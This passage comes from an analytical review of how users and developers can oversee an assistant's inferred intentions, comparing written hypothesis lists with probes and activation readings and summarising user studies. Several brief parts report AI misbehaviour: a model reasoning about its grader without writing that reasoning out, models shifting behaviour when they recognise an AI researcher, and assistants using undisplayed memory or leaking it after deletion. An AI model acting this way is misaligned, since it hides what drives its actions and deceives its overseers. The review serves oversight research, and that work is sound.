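| Compact user representation | The model's own multiple-choice answers | It may miss beliefs that the model doesn't report when asked |
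| Decoder trained on revealed beliefs | Beliefs that show in the model's replies | It learns only from beliefs that affect some reply |
| Descriptions of activations | The activations themselves | Nobody has to choose the topics, but details may be invented |

Choi and colleagues note that more than one representation can allow a belief to be read correctly and controlled, and that the model may not have a well-defined "true" representation. They suggest judging a reading by whether it predicts what the model will do, including after deliberate changes. This is a sensible standard for oversight, and it applies equally well to a written list.

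### Written lists and internal readings compared

| | Written list | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only the text that the assistant produces | The model's activations, and usually a probe or decoder trained for that model |
| Readability | Sentences that a user can understand | Scores, loosely described concepts, or sentences that may contain inventions |
| Coverage | Whatever the model proposes and puts into words | Whatever someone built a probe for or asks about; descriptions cover more but are less precise |
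| Correction | Edit a sentence, and the action follows if there is no bypass | Change the activations, with partial success and possible side effects |

The two routes differ most in who can use them. Anyone can ask a commercial assistant for a list, but users and outside auditors usually can't see the activations of a closed model, so they depend on its developer. Apart from the work on Claude, the experiments here used open models with no more than 70 billion parameters, most of them far smaller than today's best assistants.

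Internal readings have the most to offer on coverage. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names and backgrounds of 280 people, some of them well-known AI researchers. For the researchers, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and for one of them 5 points less. These shifts are small, but the models mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of their reasoning traces. A written list could easily leave out such a belief. Zhong and colleagues didn't look at activations, so their study doesn't show that a probe would have found it.

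A list of what the user wants also won't show what the assistant believes about an automated grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, their method picked up reasoning about grading that the model had not written out.

For ordinary intentions, though, internal methods are currently less specific than a list of hypotheses. Holmov and colleagues use 13 attributes, including "user intent", which can be benign or adversarial. This attribute can't distinguish the three readings of the downloads request because all three are benign. A developer could build probes to tell H1, H2 and H3 apart, but would have to anticipate those readings. GOOD and REVOIR use a language model to propose hypotheses because of this problem. A decoder that takes free-form questions needs no new probe, but someone still has to think to ask whether the user is worried about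 an audience.

It is also harder to make corrections last. Steering changes the activations in one run, but the remark about the presentation remains in the conversation. Tsvilodub and colleagues found signs that the Bayes-trained model gathered evidence from all the earlier rounds at once, rather than updating a stored belief after each round. If assistants generally work this way, an overseer has no stored belief to correct permanently, and the program would have to apply the steering each time the model acted.

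### Using each to check the other

The two methods fail in different ways, so a developer could learn something from running both. Suppose the assistant's list gives H3 a weight of 0.1, but a decoder finds a strong belief in the model that the user is worried about privacy. Either the list or the decoder is wrong, or the model has the belief but isn't using it. Any of these would be a reason to ask the user before moving files.

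Internal readings could also test for a bypass. After the user strikes out H3, a developer can read the model's activations while it chooses an action. If the privacy belief is still there, it may be influencing the choice, or the model may hold it without using it. To find out, the developer can steer against the belief and see whether the assistant stops hiding files.

The list of hypotheses can also supply questions to ask a decoder, including questions about hypotheses with low weights. Free-form descriptions could suggest hypotheses missing from the list. A person or another model would then check these against the conversation, because the descriptions may contain invented details.

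These checks are useful only if the two sources are reasonably independent. A probe trained to predict the model's written lists will tend to agree with them even when they are wrong, so a decoder trained on the model's behaviour would be a better check. Because asking for a list can change the reply, the developer should also take some readings from runs where the model wasn't asked for a list.

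Disagreements would be too common to show users every time. Suppose that 1 list in 100 omits an important belief, and that the internal reading catches 80% of these omissions but also wrongly flags 10% of sound lists (these numbers are invented). In 1,000 conversations, there would be 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A developer looking for patterns can review 107 conversations, but a user who was interrupted that often, mostly by false alarms, would soon stop reading the warnings. An assistant could reserve warnings for actions it can't undo, such as emptying the recycle bin.

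## Can people find and fix the errors in the list?

To fix an error on the list, an overseer has to read the list, notice the error and make a change that works. Suppose a user reads half of the lists, notices 60% of the errors in them and successfully corrects 80% of the errors they notice (these numbers are invented). The user fixes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%, of all the errors. Making the list perfectly faithful would improve only the 80% figure, so it could raise the total to 30% at most.

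### What each overseer knows

| Overseer | Knows | Time for one list | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What they want, if they have decided | Seconds | The hypotheses about this request |
| Developer | How the program works and what happened in many other conversations | None for most lists, hours for a sample | Prompts, models, thresholds and rules for all users |
| Outside auditor | How to test such systems | Hours for a sample | Usually nothing directly |

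Only the user knows for certain whether the remark about three o'clock had anything to do with payslips. But people delegate tasks like this to save time, so the user may only glance at the list.

An auditor can spend an hour on one conversation but, like the assistant, has to infer the user's intent from it and may make the same mistake. People who judged Cheng and colleagues' lists only modestly favoured the model's top-ranked guess, yet they rated the GPT-4o guesses they chose 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy on average. So an auditor who finds a hypothesis convincing has learned fairly little about whether it is right.

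A developer can compare many lists with what users did next, such as whether they complained, even without knowing what any one user wanted.

### Statements that people judged about themselves

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that observes someone's computer activity and writes statements about them, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation is on the screen, the system might write "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0 and guess that the user needs a suit with a confidence of 0.4. As new evidence arrives, it retrieves and revises related statements.

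In the first test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails, and each judged ten of its statements. They marked 76% as correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. Simpler versions without retrieval were about as accurate, but participants preferred the full system's statements.

Shaikh and colleagues evaluated the system's confidences with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. The system scored 0.17, but assigning 76% confidence to every statement would have scored about 0.18. In a second study, five people let the system observe their screens for five days. They marked 79% of the statements as correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every statement.

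Shaikh and colleagues nevertheless describe both results as calibrated, because most of the error came from too little confidence. Underconfidence is the safer mistake for an assistant that acts on its beliefs, but it makes a low confidence score a poor reason for an overseer to skip a statement.

Participants reacted very differently to statements they had marked as correct. One felt validated when they read that unread emails might be causing stress, while another found such statements judgmental. A third would have preferred to hide the statements about their abilities, even true ones, and see only the system's suggestions. In the email test, the system also inferred one person's interests from a phishing message, with fairly high confidence. Outsiders can therefore add entries to a list without the user's knowledge.

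In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) adapted this system to people's ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences about themselves and rated 77% as accurate. They were mostly curious rather than upset, although 14 felt uncomfortable about at least one inference.

Many of the mistakes came from treating material for a task as information about the person. The system assumed that a detail in a pasted job advert was true of the applicant, and treated a single request as a habit. It linked each inference to the messages behind it, and participants used these links to work out what had gone wrong and what to correct. An intent list could include similar links with little extra effort. A user who reads "private files out of sight, because you mentioned presenting at three" can reject the inference without guessing where it came from.

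Neither study tested whether corrections work. Shaikh and colleagues' system lets people edit its statements, but the participants labeled them instead. Monteiro and colleagues' tool estimated what a model could infer from the chats and had no connection to ChatGPT's own picture of the user.

### Dashboards for a model's internal readings

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, an early attempt to let ordinary users correct a model's internal beliefs. TalkTuner used probes to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 model. A panel beside the chat displayed the estimates, and users could click to override them, which steered the model. These attributes are not intents, but the panel let people read a belief, change it and see the effect.

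Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used TalkTuner for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, the estimates were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

People found errors and used the controls. One man who kept getting suggestions for dresses could see that the model had classified him as female. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, often by trying different settings. When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened a requested ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

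However, the true setting didn't always produce the best answer. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. If accurate entries lead to worse help, users have a reason to enter false ones, and a developer who later studies the lists will get wrong information about those users.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a larger, randomised experiment with 246 people. The display showed the chatbot's own traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, rather than its picture of the user. The experiment is still relevant because it tests whether ordinary people can use readings from a model's activations.

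Participants talked to a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated six of its traits. In the main session, one group had no display, another saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message. Karny and colleagues measured error by comparing the ratings with the average trait scores calculated from the chatbot's activations. Seeing either chart reduced the error by about a third of a standard deviation compared with seeing none, and the changing chart reduced it by a similar amount compared with the fixed one.

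The correct answers in this experiment came from the same readings as the display, so anyone who trusted the display would tend to do well. One participant ignored it, read the replies and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", although its empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error. But they had checked the scores against instructions written to produce different levels of each trait, not against people's judgements of the replies, so the participant may have been right. The experiment shows that people can read such a display, but it is weaker evidence that they understood the chatbot better.

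*Neural Transparency* (Karny, 2025) describes an earlier study of a similar display, in which people designing their own chatbots misjudged 11 of 15 traits. Seeing the display didn't change their designs, so even a good reading may not lead people to correct anything.

### Programmers using a model of their preferences

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing corrections in everyday work. It pairs a coding agent with a second agent that keeps a written model of the programmer, made up of past sessions, a summary of what the programmer wanted in each, and an overall profile. When the coding agent consults the second agent, it suggests what the programmer probably wants now.

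Seventeen professional programmers used the system for three weeks on their own work. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions, edited 12% and rejected 14%. In a sample of 50, successful suggestions typically had a stated confidence of 90 to 95%, while failed ones often had a lower confidence, such as 70%. Suggestions were much less successful when the programmer's request was extremely vague, which is when an intent list would be most useful.

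The study had no comparison group. To protect privacy, Zhou and colleagues didn't collect the code or the conversations, so the figures don't show whether the accepted suggestions were right or whether the edits helped. Participants also edited individual suggestions, and a faulty entry in the underlying profile could keep producing bad ones.

### Long-term profiles and the present request

Most of these systems keep a long-term profile, whereas an intent hypothesis is about what the user wants from the current request. A profile can change the hypotheses' priors. For example, if the profile contains "cares about privacy", this might raise H3's prior from 0.2 to 0.4, leaving 0.3 each for H1 and H2. After the remark about the presentation, H3's posterior would then be 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, instead of 0.5. If the user deletes H3 but the profile stays the same, the next request will start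 with the same bias.

The entries also go out of date at different speeds. Shaikh and colleagues' system gives each statement a decay score, so that "is a Ph.D. student" outlasts "is debugging a memory leak". Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted inferences to expire after a task if they were useful only for that task.

Commercial assistants already keep such profiles. ChatGPT's memory is one, and its users seldom create entries deliberately. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about real users and found that only 4% came from an explicit request to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share for 7,051 memory updates and contrasts it with OpenAI's assurance that users control what ChatGPT remembers.

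Some of ChatGPT's memories are close to intent hypotheses. About half of the memories in Dash and colleagues' sample described the user's mental states, most often desires. They were usually well grounded in what the user had written, but ChatGPT turned a request for "bands like Nirvana" into "User likes Nirvana". Of the 80 people in the study, 25 had asked ChatGPT at least once to update its memory. This count covers only requests made in the chat, so it doesn't show how often people open the list of memories and correct it.

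The visible list can also be incomplete. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, told five assistants about invented users with 83 personal attributes, then compared the memories on display with what specific questions could recover:

| Assistant | Attributes on the visible list | Attributes recovered by specific questions | Leakage rate for specific questions after deletion |
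|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 0.0% |

These results come from conversations that contained no request to remember anything. The deletion figures are erratic. Copilot's leakage fell only from 24.8% to 23.8% in these tests, but it fell from 33.3% to 1.9% when the conversations had included phrases such as "remember this". The study used only two invented users, and an assistant can guess some attributes, although Jarin and colleagues chose unusual values to make this harder. The gap between the first two columns matters more for oversight, because information that an assistant uses but does not display is a bypass that would remain even if a user corrected every visible entry.

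### Too many hypotheses to read

A user who has to read five hypotheses before every action will soon stop reading them. The obvious remedy is to show only the hypotheses that would change the action.

A simple way to choose which hypotheses to show the user is to remove each one in turn and see whether a different action becomes best. In the worked correction, this happens only when H3 is removed, so the user needs to see only one sentence, "I think you want private files out of sight". If no single removal changes the best action, the assistant shows nothing.

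This test fails when the list contains duplicates. Suppose the list also contains H4, the earlier rewording of H3 with the same weight. If the program removes H3 and rescales the rest, H4 gets a weight of 0.5 and the assistant still hides the files. The same happens if it removes H4. Neither hypothesis passes the test, so the user sees nothing, although together they determine the action. The program should therefore group hypotheses that favour the same action and remove each group as a whole.

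The filter also depends on the assistant's own utilities, and it can't show a hypothesis that isn't on the list. Before an irreversible action, the assistant should therefore skip the filter and let the user type a different interpretation.

### Over-trust in a tidy list

Three short sentences with weights to three decimal places look authoritative. A user may assume the assistant has considered everything and approve the list without thinking about it.

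*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which explanations often barely reduced people's over-reliance on AI. Designs that made people think before accepting an answer worked better, as did explanations that people had asked for or that appeared when the system did something unexpected. The review also found that most interfaces for inspecting a model's internals serve expert auditors, and few serve ordinary users.

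One participant in Karny and colleagues' study used the fixed chart to guide their ratings and concluded that the chatbot had behaved as expected. They rated it as mildly sycophantic, almost exactly as they had predicted, although it had scored strongly towards honesty on 10 of 13 turns. Another participant with a fixed chart noticed that the chatbot seemed much less caring than the chart suggested and relied on its replies instead. An intent list that doesn't change after new messages could mislead people in the same way, so it should at least show when the assistant last updated it.

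People can also become overconfident without a display. Participants without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, while those with a chart did not. For risky actions, an assistant could ask the user to choose between two readings without showing the weights, so the user has to think before learning which one the assistant favours.

### Vague wording

Nearly anyone would approve "The user wants a tidy, well-organised folder", whether they want their files deleted, sorted or hidden. The assistant therefore learns almost nothing when a user approves such a sentence.

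A user's approval of a hypothesis is weak evidence that the assistant understood them if they would probably have approved the wording anyway. Suppose a hypothesis has a weight of 0.5, and 95% of users would approve its wording if the assistant had understood them. If 80% would approve it even when the assistant had misunderstood them, then by Bayes' rule approval raises the weight only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 0.54. If a more specific wording reduced that 80% to 10%, approval would raise the weight to 0.90.

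Some statements in the email study have this weakness, such as that a person "is aware of the risks associated with investing" or is proactive about managing notifications. Participants could truthfully mark these as correct, but so could many other people. One participant praised the system by recommending it as a replacement for zodiac signs. Similarly, a programmer who accepts "keep your code edit minimal" may be agreeing with a rule that most programmers would accept.

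A developer could test whether hypotheses are too vague by showing people some that were written for someone else's request. If people approve these almost as often as the ones written for their own requests, the wording is too general. The assistant can also say what it will do based on each hypothesis, such as "You want nothing deleted, so I'll keep all 40 installers". A user who wanted the installers gone would probably notice the error.

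### Suggestions that change what the user wants

A user who only wanted more disk space may read "private files out of sight" and start to worry about the audience. If they then approve H3, it has become true partly because the assistant suggested it.

This can be helpful. One person was glad when Shaikh and colleagues' assistant prompted them to listen to a podcast that had long been on their to-do list. ToM-SWE suggested following the Linux development philosophy, and Zhou and colleagues present this suggestion as novel and suited to the programmer's preferences. People often haven't worked out what they want, and a good assistant can help them decide.

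If a suggestion changes what the user wants, their approval no longer shows whether the assistant had understood them. If the assistant also stores the approved hypothesis in a profile, it will assign similar hypotheses a higher prior later and may make the same suggestion more often. Such influence could partly explain the high acceptance rate in ToM-SWE, since the study recorded how programmers responded to suggestions but not what they would have asked for without them.

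An assistant can reduce the effect by asking an open question before it shows the list, at least when the stakes are high. It can also store the user's own words separately from hypotheses that the user merely approved, and give those hypotheses less weight when it handles future requests.

### The privacy of inferred intentions

An inferred motive can reveal more than the instruction. For example, a user might give the harmless instruction "Clean up my downloads folder" just before connecting their laptop to a projector. If the assistant displays "the user wants to hide payslips from colleagues," those colleagues could read it.

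People care a good deal about who sees such inferences. Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on their behalf. An assistant that sends email can also accidentally disclose information about its user. When Jarin and colleagues had Gemini write emails to third parties, it revealed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, although the conversations hadn't mentioned them.

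One option is to keep the list on the user's device and delete it when the task is finished. This protects the user but removes the record that a developer or auditor would need. Zhou and colleagues, for example, left out data to protect programmers, but those data would have shown whether the suggestions were any good. Auditors can avoid part of the problem by working with volunteers or invented users, and a developer could record how often users strike out hypotheses but not the text of the hypotheses.

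### Tests with real users

Nearly all of GOOD's and REVOIR's results come from simulated users, who never look at the list. They don't get bored or skim, and the only downside of reading for them is whatever penalty the designer chooses. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated users may know too much and comply too readily.

ToM-SWE's most impressive result also comes from tests with simulated programmers. It solved 59.7% of the benchmark tasks, compared with 18.1% for the same coding agent without a model of the user. The study with real programmers didn't measure how many tasks the system solved. The simulated programmers were also more likely to give failed work high ratings when the agent had a model of them (21.5% against 8.8%). Zhou and colleagues examined 44 of these cases and concluded that the simulated programmers were rewarding careful work and clear communication. Real people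 might do the same, and their satisfaction would then be a poor measure of whether they had noticed the assistant's mistakes.

None of the studies with people showed them a weighted list of hypotheses about what their own current request meant, planted errors in it and counted how many they fixed. In such an experiment, participants would first write down privately what they wanted. Some would then see a list, others a proposed plan, and others a one-sentence restatement. The planted errors should include a wrong hypothesis with the highest weight, a missing goal and a sentence too vague to reject. Researchers would also have to count the correct hypotheses that participants struck out by mistake and measure how long they spent reading.

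The experiment would need nearly 400 planted errors for each type of display to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one. With 18 participants per display, about the number in several of these studies, each person would have to encounter more than 20 errors, and by then they would probably be checking far more carefully than they do at home.
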